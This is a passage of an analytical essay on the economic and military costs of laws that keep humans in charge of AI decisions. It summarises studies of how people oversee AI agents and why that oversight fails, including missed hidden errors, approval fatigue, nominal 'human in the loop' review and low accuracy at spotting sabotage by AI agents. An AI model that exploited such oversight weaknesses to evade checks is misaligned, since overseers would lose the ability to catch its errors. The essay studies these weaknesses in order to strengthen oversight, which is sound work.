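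The combination did slightly better than the better partner alone when there was feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse when there was none (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

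Even if feedback works, many decision-makers would get little of it. A loan officer finds out years later whether a borrower repaid, and never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have.

Even experts can fail to make good use of AI advice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred professional radiologists by Alex Moehring and others. The AI tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who had the tool did about as well on average as those who did not. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were often based on the same information.

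The alternative is to give each decision to the human or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. The AI got 68.9% of the test questions right, while the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3%.

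The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Sorting questions perfectly between people and the AI would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the researchers sorted mainly by the AI's confidence, which was often as high when it was wrong as when it was right. They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure of. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

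The participants were members of the public. Experts might have caught more of the AI's errors, but a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would have left fewer to catch.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had more success sorting cases by confidence. Their best policy let AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost no benefit. This suggests that a law requiring human decisions only in uncertain cases could keep most of the benefit at much lower cost. But the AI's confidence would then determine which cases people decided, so they would never get the ones where it was confident but wrong.

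### People supervising AI agents

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and its supervisor usually sees only the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six programming tasks and an agent to do the coding. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

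Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of tasks where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the gain. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when one error-free task came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because errors are much rarer in real workplaces than in this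 experiment, where the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks.

Better displays may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a technology company who supervised a web-browsing agent. In the first study, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it could not find. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three found the right answer.

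The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display were. People who accepted wrong answers in the second study often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

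In these studies, people oversee AI by checking short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field for relying on such experiments and losing touch with how people oversee AI at work. Bank employees know their customers and have careers at stake, so they may check more carefully than volunteers. But they also check for months or years instead of an hour, and get tired.

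### Why checking gets more expensive as AI improves

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that better AI makes supervision harder to pay for. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, explains that someone who checks a reliable system spends nearly all her effort on work that was already correct.

Suppose a careful check of one loan application costs an officer effort that she values at $5, and it always reveals an error if there is one. The bank cannot see whether she checked. It learns only whether the final decision was right, and pays her a bonus for each correct one. If the AI is wrong on 10% of applications, an officer who signs without checking still earns the bonus 90% of the time. Checking raises her chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so it is worth $5 to her only if the bonus is at least $50. In general,

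bonus ≥ cost of checking ÷ AI's error rate.

Suppose also that each wrong decision costs the bank $2,000.

| AI's error rate | Bonus the officer needs per correct decision | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $200 |
| 1% | $500 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $2 |

At an error rate of 10%, the bank is willing to pay for checking. At 1%, a check is still worth making because it takes $5 of effort and prevents a $20 loss, but the bank would have to pay $500 to get it. At 0.1%, the effort of checking is worth more than the loss it prevents. A law could still require the officer's signature at the two lower rates, but the bank would have no reason to pay for more than the signature.

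According to Knowledge at Wharton, some firms will probably delay using advanced AI, while others will rely on it completely and accept occasional failures. A firm might also choose a less reliable system to keep employees alert.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the same problem arises under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, not just this simple bonus. The payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The paper's solution is to plant errors. If the bank puts a false AI recommendation into 5% of applications and pays the officer $100 for each one she catches, checking earns her an average of $5 per application, however good the AI is. The test applications that a regulator could use to measure officers' attention would then also help sustain it, provided that officers could not tell them from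 real ones.

Planting errors solves the problem in the second row of the table but not in the third, where even an honest check is not worth doing. It also cannot make people better at checking. Many participants in the programming study wrongly believed they had checked well enough.

The argument assumes that people check AI's work only for money. Many loan officers and doctors take pride in careful work, although Knowledge at Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough when AI rarely fails. Evidence on effort partly supports that doubt. Agarwal and colleagues found that people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that better incentives improved the joint performance of people and AI, but participants found the work more mentally demanding and completed fewer tasks.

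### How supervision can wear down skill

People may also become less able to check an AI's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practice, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails.

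Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on automation became less watchful and worse at critical thinking. Beginners may never acquire the skill. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents face so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence on AI agents is early, but the older research on automation covers decades.

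They recommend rotating supervisors, training them to notice their own fatigue, and building pauses into the software at important steps. The Wharton discussion also suggests taking AI away occasionally so that people keep practicing.

If a law requires loan officers to decide applications themselves, they stay in practice. A law that lets them approve the AI's decisions instead costs less, because each application takes less time, but after a few years they may be unable to do the job without AI. The cheaper law would then preserve less of the skill that was supposed to help offset its cost.

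### Where people still add value

AI still falls short of professionals on much paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The professional's work was better on the other projects, nearly three in five. But this advantage is shrinking fast, since the best agent scored only 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

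AI already far outperforms physicians on some tests of medical diagnosis. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In Microsoft AI's later study, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

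Suppose the system diagnoses 100 of the hardest cases and a physician then reviews them. The system is right on 83, so she can help only with the other 17. If she corrects 5 of those, she must wrongly overrule the system on fewer than 5 of the 83 to improve the overall result. That is hard for someone who would get most of these cases wrong alone. However, the cases were simulated and tested only diagnosis, while a physician also examines patients and helps them choose between treatments.

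People still catch some errors that AI misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by teams of AI agents and a person. Of all corrections, 8–18% came from the person catching others' mistakes. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In Xu and colleagues' tests on deception, people recognized patterns familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI was better at finding technical threats.

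People also have to say what they want. Participants in the study of browser agents often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to stay important even as models improve. Criminal sentencing also requires people to say what they want, because they disagree about how to weigh punishment against rehabilitation. But citizens can set such aims through a law or a guideline without deciding every case.

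Finally, a firm may delegate a decision to AI even though people would make it better, because AI is cheap and somebody else bears the loss. A bank that refuses a loan to a sound business loses a little interest income, while the owner may lose the business. A law requiring a human to decide could then raise the country's output even though it lowers the bank's profit. This is the strongest argument that keeping humans in charge has an offsetting benefit that firms would not provide on their own, but it weakens as AI comes to judge loans better than loan officers do.

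### Benefits outside the experiments, and who receives them

Experiments on accuracy cannot measure all the possible effects of a restraint. Supporters also hope for accountability, public trust, retained skill, the ability to reverse course, and protection against AI systems that pursue goals their users did not intend. A country deciding whether it can afford a restraint has to consider who receives these benefits, because only the part it receives itself lowers its net cost. A *captured benefit* goes to the country that bears the cost, while a *shared benefit* goes largely to the rest of the world.

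Accountability mostly benefits those who bear the cost of keeping humans in charge. If a named bank officer has to justify each refusal, customers can challenge her reasons, and the bank may correct more of its mistakes. But the officer must have some real influence on the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that firms and governments can use a nominal "human in the loop" to make a system look safe. Some European rights to an explanation apply only to fully automated decisions, so adding a person who changes nothing can leave customers with less protection. A country might achieve much of the same accountability without the officer by making the bank liable for bad decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

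A country that keeps humans in charge also gets most of the benefit from public trust, since its citizens mainly deal with the country's own courts, hospitals and banks. That trust offsets some of the cost if, for example, it leads people to appeal fewer decisions or seek treatment earlier. If citizens simply prefer that humans decide, that preference is part of their willingness to pay the cost and doesn't reduce it. Keeping humans in charge could also reduce trust if people learned that officials had been signing whatever the AI proposed.

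Keeping people skilled works like insurance against losing AI services, which can become unavailable without much warning. Most of the benefit stays in the country because the skilled people live there. Anthropic once suspended and later restored access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the invented country, suppose there is a 4% chance each year that the banks lose their AI for several months. This would cost $2,000 per person if nobody else could assess loans, and $500 if experienced officers could step in. Keeping the officers' skills is then worth 4% of the $1,500 difference, or $60 per person a year, compared with the $600 gross cost of the law on loan decisions.

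That is far too little to justify the full law. It could justify having officers decide one application in twenty without AI, which would cost about $30, if that were enough practice to keep them competent. Arranging a second AI supplier might cost the banks even less, but it would not help if both systems failed for the same reason.

The ability to reverse course protects against the larger danger that delegation itself turns out to be a mistake. It depends on the same skilled people, so the country that keeps them gets most of this benefit too. Some of it spreads abroad, because other countries could copy the working institutions and hire some of the people who ran them. The benefit is hard to value because nobody knows how likely a reversal is, but it could be large where mistakes take a long time to show.

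Protection against misaligned AI is the most widely shared benefit, though some of it is local, as when an officer notices that a bank's AI is approving loans to fake companies. People's ability to catch such behavior is limited, however. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests of recognizing sabotage by AI agents, people were right 42% of the time and the AI 58%. But people are less likely than another AI to share the blind spots of the system they are watching.

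The worst harms from misaligned AI would cross borders. A country that keeps people in charge of its own banks and ministries is still exposed to systems that other countries let run freely, and those countries benefit if its caution makes a global disaster less likely. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's people adopts a restraint with a gross cost of $600 per resident, and the restraint reduces the worldwide danger by an amount worth ten times its total cost. If that benefit is spread evenly across the world, each resident pays $600 and receives $60. The world gains, but the country has a reason to drop the restraint. If twenty such countries adopted it and the benefits added up, each resident would receive $1,200 for the same $600. Shared benefits of this kind are therefore a reason for countries to restrain delegation together, but they do little to help one country keep a restraint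 alone.

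## How large and how fast the economic gains from delegation are

A country has to weigh any benefits of restraining delegation against the output it gives up. A labor rule that makes workers 5% less productive usually leaves a country 5% poorer, both now and in forty years. But if AI keeps adding to growth abroad and a restraint prevents that growth at home, the loss compounds.

Suppose two countries start with equal incomes. One grows at a rate g, and the leader grows at a faster rate G. After t years, the slower country is poorer than the leader by

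1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + G))^t.

| Loss compared with the leader | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Growth of 2% instead of 3% | 9% | 18% | 32% |
| Growth of 0% instead of 3% | 26% | 45% | 69% |

Growing one percentage point slower each year starts to cost more than the 5% rule in the sixth year. Labor rules can also slow growth, for example by discouraging new firms, and the research on codetermination could not have detected a loss of 0.2 points a year. But a loss of a full point a year would be far larger than any that research suggests.

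### Refusing AI and adopting it late

The last two rows of the table describe a country that never catches up. A parliament might instead wait until other countries have tried a system and then allow it. If a country always adopts three years late, its income equals the leader's income three years earlier. It is then about 8.5% poorer than the leader (1 − 1/1.03³) if the leader grows 3% a year, and about 54% poorer if the leader grows 30% a year. The percentage gap stays constant in both cases because the countries grow at the same rate.

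These figures assume that all of the country's growth is delayed by three years. If delegation accounts for only one of the leader's three percentage points of growth, a three-year delay in delegation alone costs about 3%.

The gap is constant only while the leader's growth is steady. If the leader speeds up from 3% to 30%, the follower's shortfall widens from 8.5% to 54% over three years, until the follower speeds up as well. A delay that costs a country 5% of its income lasts about 21 months when the leader grows 3% a year, but only about ten weeks when the leader grows 30%. A parliament can learn a good deal about a new system in 21 months, but ten weeks is barely enough time to hold hearings.

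A delay slows growth if it keeps getting longer. Suppose regulators must review every new system before banks may let it decide loans, and systems arrive faster than the regulators can review them. If the backlog grows by four months every year, the country adopts only eight months of progress each year. It then grows about 2% while the leader grows 3% (the second row of the table). People may also leave, because at 30% growth a worker in the lagging country could more than double her income by moving to the leader. The lagging country would then lose some of the people it needs to catch up.

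The more serious danger is a lead that rivals can't close. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what happens once AI does all AI research. More capable systems then do more research, but improvements become harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with a number called r. If r is above 1, the extra research outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. AI would then advance as much in about five weeks as it does in a year now, and a rival three years behind would be missing thirty years of progress at today's pace.

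That would hurt a country that had slowed its AI research much more than one that had only restrained delegation. The second country's losses would be permanent only if it had no leading laboratories of its own and foreign suppliers refused to sell to it, or if its firms had lost customers who would not come back. Banks that lend to local businesses are less likely to lose customers permanently than firms in markets where the first large supplier tends to keep them all.

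Waiting also has benefits, since a late adopter can see which kinds of delegation went wrong elsewhere. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that gradual adoption of a powerful technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and partly fall on people other than its users.

### What falling prices mean for late adopters

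The price of AI falls so fast that a late adopter can skip the most expensive years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a system first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

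At the average rate of price decline, AI work that costs an early adopter $1 million a year costs about $6,000 a year two years later. A late adopter can therefore catch up cheaply, at least on the AI itself, which makes delay look much better than refusal. But the early adopter's price falls too, so the late adopter saves only what the early adopter spent in the first two years, and gives up whatever that spending produced.

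Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader commented that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price. Another pointed out that finished work also requires repeated attempts and a person to sign off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

Suppose a bank must have an officer review each loan application, a restraint that adds $20 to the $10 cost of the AI's work. A year later, the AI's work costs 77 cents and the review still costs $20. Review has risen from two-thirds of the total cost to 96%, and the bank's managers will certainly notice. But the bank is still only $20 per application worse off than one that doesn't have to pay for review.

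Cheaper AI raises the cost of the restraint in a different way, by making new decisions worthwhile. An unrestrained bank might reassess a small firm's credit limit every week for 77 cents, but few banks would do that if each decision also required a $20 review.

### How much growth economists expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of 25, even excluding forecasts of explosive growth. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite three estimates from 2023 to 2025: 0.1% a year from Daron Acemoglu, 1.5% from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and 2.5% from the consultancy McKinsey.

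*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Acemoglu's method as combining evidence on which tasks AI can do with estimates of how much money it saves on them. For example, if AI takes over 5% of all work by value and does it 14% more cheaply, productivity rises by 0.7%, or less than 0.1% a year over ten years. A briefing from the American think tank Brookings (2026) reports an upper bound of 0.66% over ten years from a calculation of this type. Aghion and Bunel got a higher figure partly by looking at how much earlier technologies, such as electricity, had raised productivity.

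If growth without AI is 2% a year and the extra growth lasts for twenty years, a country that forgoes all of it ends up with these losses:

| Estimate | Extra growth a year (percentage points) | Loss after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.5 | 25% |
| McKinsey | 2.5 | 38% |

By Acemoglu's estimate, refusing AI altogether would cost a country less than a 5% labor rule would. But his result depends on how many tasks AI can do profitably, and steeply rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that this number has grown quickly.

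Newer models cover the possibility that AI can eventually do almost everything. In the most cautious prominent example, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of American production to past data. They expect AI's gains to arrive slowly because production depends on *weak links*, tasks that hold back the whole process however well the other tasks go.

Suppose a bank processes a loan in ten one-hour steps, and AI cuts each step it takes over to six minutes. Automating the first step reduces the total from 10 hours to 9.1, so the bank can process 10% more loans. Automating the last step reduces the total from 1.9 hours to 1, so the bank can process 90% more, and most of the gain therefore comes at the end. The same pattern appears in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which simulated an economy where full automation eventually multiplies output by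 100. Growth came later when tasks depended more on one another. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's calculations suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, everything AI takes over improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's paper, predicts at least 30% a year by then, on the expectation that automation will happen earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast is among the scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*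 (2026), thought growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. A country that grew 2% a year for twenty years while the leader grew 30% would end up more than 99% poorer than the leader.

Weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about the speed of automation, and past data are a poor guide to that speed if AI can learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could replace old ones. But *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes that a 2026 analysis by Davidson found that the conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research are hard to meet.

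### Whether faster growth has begun

Official statistics do not yet show a break from past productivity growth. American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), close to the 1.9% a year that Krugman reported for 1959–73. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. Single-quarter figures vary a lot.

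McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose 2.5% over the same year, partly because hours worked fell 0.5%. The United States develops most of the leading AI models, so if having them at home already made a large difference to productivity, one would expect the country to be ahead of Britain.

Small measured productivity gains so far are weak evidence against large gains later. Firms have to retrain staff and rebuild their procedures before a new technology makes them more productive, and measured productivity can fall in the meantime. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Brookings cites a survey in which about 90% of firms had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment in the previous three years, although most were using it.

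Forecasts of AI's abilities have meanwhile become much more aggressive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

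Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest influence on their change of mind was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

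Much depends on the total speedup, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors, but several of their simpler methods give dates in the second half of 2027 or in 2028.

A system that can do all white-collar work will not immediately be used for all of it. On this point, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with most forecasts of explosive growth. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. For example, if AI designs a promising drug in a day, the clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. When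 they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues want to ease some of these bottlenecks. They ask how to make drug trials faster, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But if they are right about the pace, a country that restrains delegation would give up less economic gain than AI's abilities suggest, because many firms would not have delegated for years anyway. The loss would grow as foreign firms finished reorganizing. A parliament would have years to watch this happen, but if the timelines of Lifland and colleagues are right and adoption is quick, it might have months.

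Both groups could be right, because they are mostly forecasting different things. AI could outperform experts in 2028 and still take until 2040 to change how hospitals and courts work. It might spread faster among new firms, which have no old procedures to rebuild. A restraint would then cost most in industries that new firms can easily enter.

### Using AI and removing the person

The growth estimates mostly compare an economy with AI to one without it. A restraint on delegation lets people go on using AI, so it gives up only part of the gain:

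total gain = gain from people using AI + extra gain from letting AI decide alone.

Economists do not appear to have estimated, for a whole country, how much of the gain from AI people could obtain by using it without delegating to it. Suppose AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, as Aghion and Bunel estimate, and people using AI can obtain three-quarters of that. After twenty years, a country that restrained delegation would be 7% poorer than the leading country, rather than the 25% poorer it would be if it obtained none of the gain.

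The estimate is missing partly because much of the economic literature has assumed that automation replaces the worker completely, as *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. The paper cites field evidence that partly automated work can be much more productive without a matching cut in staff, which suggests that the first part of the gain can be large.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, suggests the opposite for some kinds of work. It argues that general-purpose AI can save the promised time only to the extent that people relax their oversight. To find a mistake in an AI's analysis, a reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself. Suppose an officer needs three hours to read a file and assess how dangerous a suspect is. AI writes an assessment in a minute, but checking it properly means reading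 the file, which takes two and a half hours. AI therefore saves less than half an hour if she checks the assessment properly, and nearly three hours if no one reviews it.

So the extra gain from removing the person is large where checking takes almost as long as doing the work, and small where a person can confirm a good answer at a glance. For a law that covers a modest part of the economy,

gross cost ≈ share of the country's work the law reserves × saving from removing the person.

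If a law reserves 1% of all work for humans and AI alone would do that work at half the cost, the country loses 0.5% of its income. If the law reserves 20%, the country loses 10%, which is twice the 5% it loses under the labor rule.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on any given task. This gives a rough idea of how the saving from delegation might grow. If AI and a human decision-maker start equally productive and AI pulls ahead by 3% a year, AI will do the task for about 45% less after twenty years. A law reserving 5% of all work for people would then cost a little over 2% of income.

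This could be too high, because a person who uses AI also gets faster as the AI improves. It could also be too low, because AI is improving faster than most earlier machines did. Human review may speed up that improvement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who check an AI's work produce the data that later trains AI to replace them.

The formula also fails when the reserved decision becomes the weak link. In the earlier example of a loan with ten steps, a law might reserve one step for an officer. When foreign banks have automated that step and one other, and the restrained bank has automated only the other, the restrained bank processes 10% fewer loans per hour. Once foreign banks have automated all ten steps and the restrained bank has automated nine, it processes 47% fewer. The losses from a restraint may therefore start small and grow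 without any change in the law, so the small losses that Jones and Tonetti's model implies for the next decade are a poor guide to later ones.

Whether the loss compounds depends largely on which decisions the law reserves for people. If people must decide loans and criminal sentences, those services cost more, but laboratories can still use AI to find better drugs and materials, and the country can import ideas from abroad. If people must approve every step of research, the law slows the discoveries that growth comes from. Exempting research would therefore greatly reduce the economic loss from a restraint, but automated AI research is what Lifland and colleagues most want companies to pause or slow.

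## Whether restraint on delegation weakens a country militarily

Citizens can choose to keep a restraint on delegation even if it makes them poorer. But if the restraint leaves their country unable to defend itself, a stronger country may decide for them whether to keep it.

### Why war selects more harshly than trade

Even the least productive country can find something to sell, but military strength depends on how a country compares with its rivals. Suppose two neighbors each have an income of 100. Over twenty years, one restrains delegation and reaches 150, while the other reaches 300. The first is 50% better off and has a richer customer next door. But if military strength follows income, it is now half as strong as a neighbor it used to equal, and that neighbor may demand territory or a say in its foreign policy.

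War is also much rarer than trade. Firms face competitors every day, but few countries have conquered another outright since 1945. A rule that weakens a country's defenses can therefore last for generations and then disappear within a few years.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, built a theory of technological change on this kind of competition. Critics of technological determinism had argued that technology only opens doors and that people choose whether to go through them. In a February 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his view, a society can ignore a new technology at first, but if another society gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second.

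His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but its weapons did fall behind Western ones. Japan's choice lasted only as long as Western countries left it alone. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. About 15 years later, the shogunate had fallen and a new government was studying Western industry.

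Dafoe's theory implies that a society keeps its freedom to choose if the technology gives little advantage in war or production, or if no rival that uses it can reach the society. Wiblin notes that the sea protected Japan, and that a state on the Asian steppe could not safely have fallen so far behind. How much choice a society seems to have also depends on the period studied, because historians who study a few years see people arguing and making choices, while those who study centuries see societies moving in the same direction. A country could therefore freely choose to limit AI for decades and still eventually abandon the limit.

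Britain's small local power systems are a less dramatic example, and perhaps closer to a restraint on delegation because their cost built up gradually. Dafoe, following the historian Thomas Hughes, says that Britain kept these systems, which suited its local democracy, until their cost became excessive around the Second World War. But in 1926 Parliament set up a body to build a national grid, so ordinary economic pressure had brought about much of the change before the war began.

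Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal, but thinks governments still fear defeat and reform to prevent it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up technology adoption, because they want to avoid attack or coercion.

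### Slower decisions and a smaller economy

Restraint could weaken the armed forces directly by slowing their decisions. Suppose 200 drones attack a base over ten minutes. If officers must approve every shot and can approve four a minute, the base can stop at most 40 drones, whereas an automated system could fire at all 200.

Restraint could also weaken the economy and technology the armed forces depend on. *Engines of Power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, argues that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer may have changed war more profoundly than particular weapons such as the aircraft carrier. If AI is a general-purpose technology, rules for banks and factories can affect the army even if they don't cover it.

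*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI will become the basis of both economic and military power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, at the time. They note that a country's power used to depend on its wealth and population. Once AI agents can do skilled work, they argue, a country can turn capital into labor by buying chips, and its power will depend on how many chips it has and how capable its AI is.

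In war, AI can sort through information from land, sea, air and computer networks faster than officers can. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect armed forces without it to be outmatched. Governments would then come to depend on automated defense through many small decisions, each saving time or money.

They also consider a sudden change, such as an AI-designed cyberweapon that might let one country dominate its rivals even though the rivals kept their nuclear weapons. A more extreme possibility is a "strategic monopoly", in which AI makes those weapons useless, for example by locating every missile submarine. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is not at all clear that such a monopoly is possible, because the leading country would have to be confident of avoiding disastrous retaliation. Without such a monopoly, a nuclear arsenal gives a lagging great power protection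 that Tokugawa Japan did not have.

A poorer country can still pay for an equal army, up to a point. If its rival spends 3% of output on defense, the country must spend

3% ÷ (1 − how much smaller its economy is).

| How much smaller its economy is | Share of output needed to match the rival |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 18% | 3.7% |
| 45% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 99% | 300% |

The United States spent roughly 9% of its output on defense in the late 1960s. At that rate, a country could match the budget of a rival that spends 3% with an economy a third as large. A country that grew one percentage point slower than its rival for twenty years could therefore still match its defense budget, but one that missed a growth explosion could not. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal strength, because the rival's money may buy better weapons. Even so, the country that introduces a weapon does not always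 use it best. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but as Hendrycks and his coauthors point out, Germany made better use of tanks in the Second.

### Exempting the armed forces

A parliament can restrain delegation in civilian life and exempt the armed forces. The European Union did so in its AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a civilian agency uses the same system, the act applies to that use.

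Labor law contains similar exemptions, and countries with strong unions have long kept different rules for their armies. The International Labour Organization's 1948 convention on the right to form unions lets each country decide how far that right extends to soldiers and police. A 1978 American law bars service members from joining military unions. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that EU limits on working time do not cover soldiers during military operations, though they can cover ordinary guard duty.

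Exempting the armed forces from a restraint on AI delegation removes most of the direct harm to them, but not the harm to the economy. The exemption is probably enough to let a small allied state keep its civilian restraint. A great power has to supply much of its own technology, so even with the exemption, it can keep the restraint only if its civilian economy does not fall too far behind. It could also exempt weapons makers, chip factories and AI laboratories, but each added exemption would leave less of the economy under the restraint.

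Exempting the military from restraint on delegation also gives up one of the main purposes of restraint, which is to preserve the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. A country might lose that check even if it kept human loan officers permanently.

### Allies and countries without frontier models

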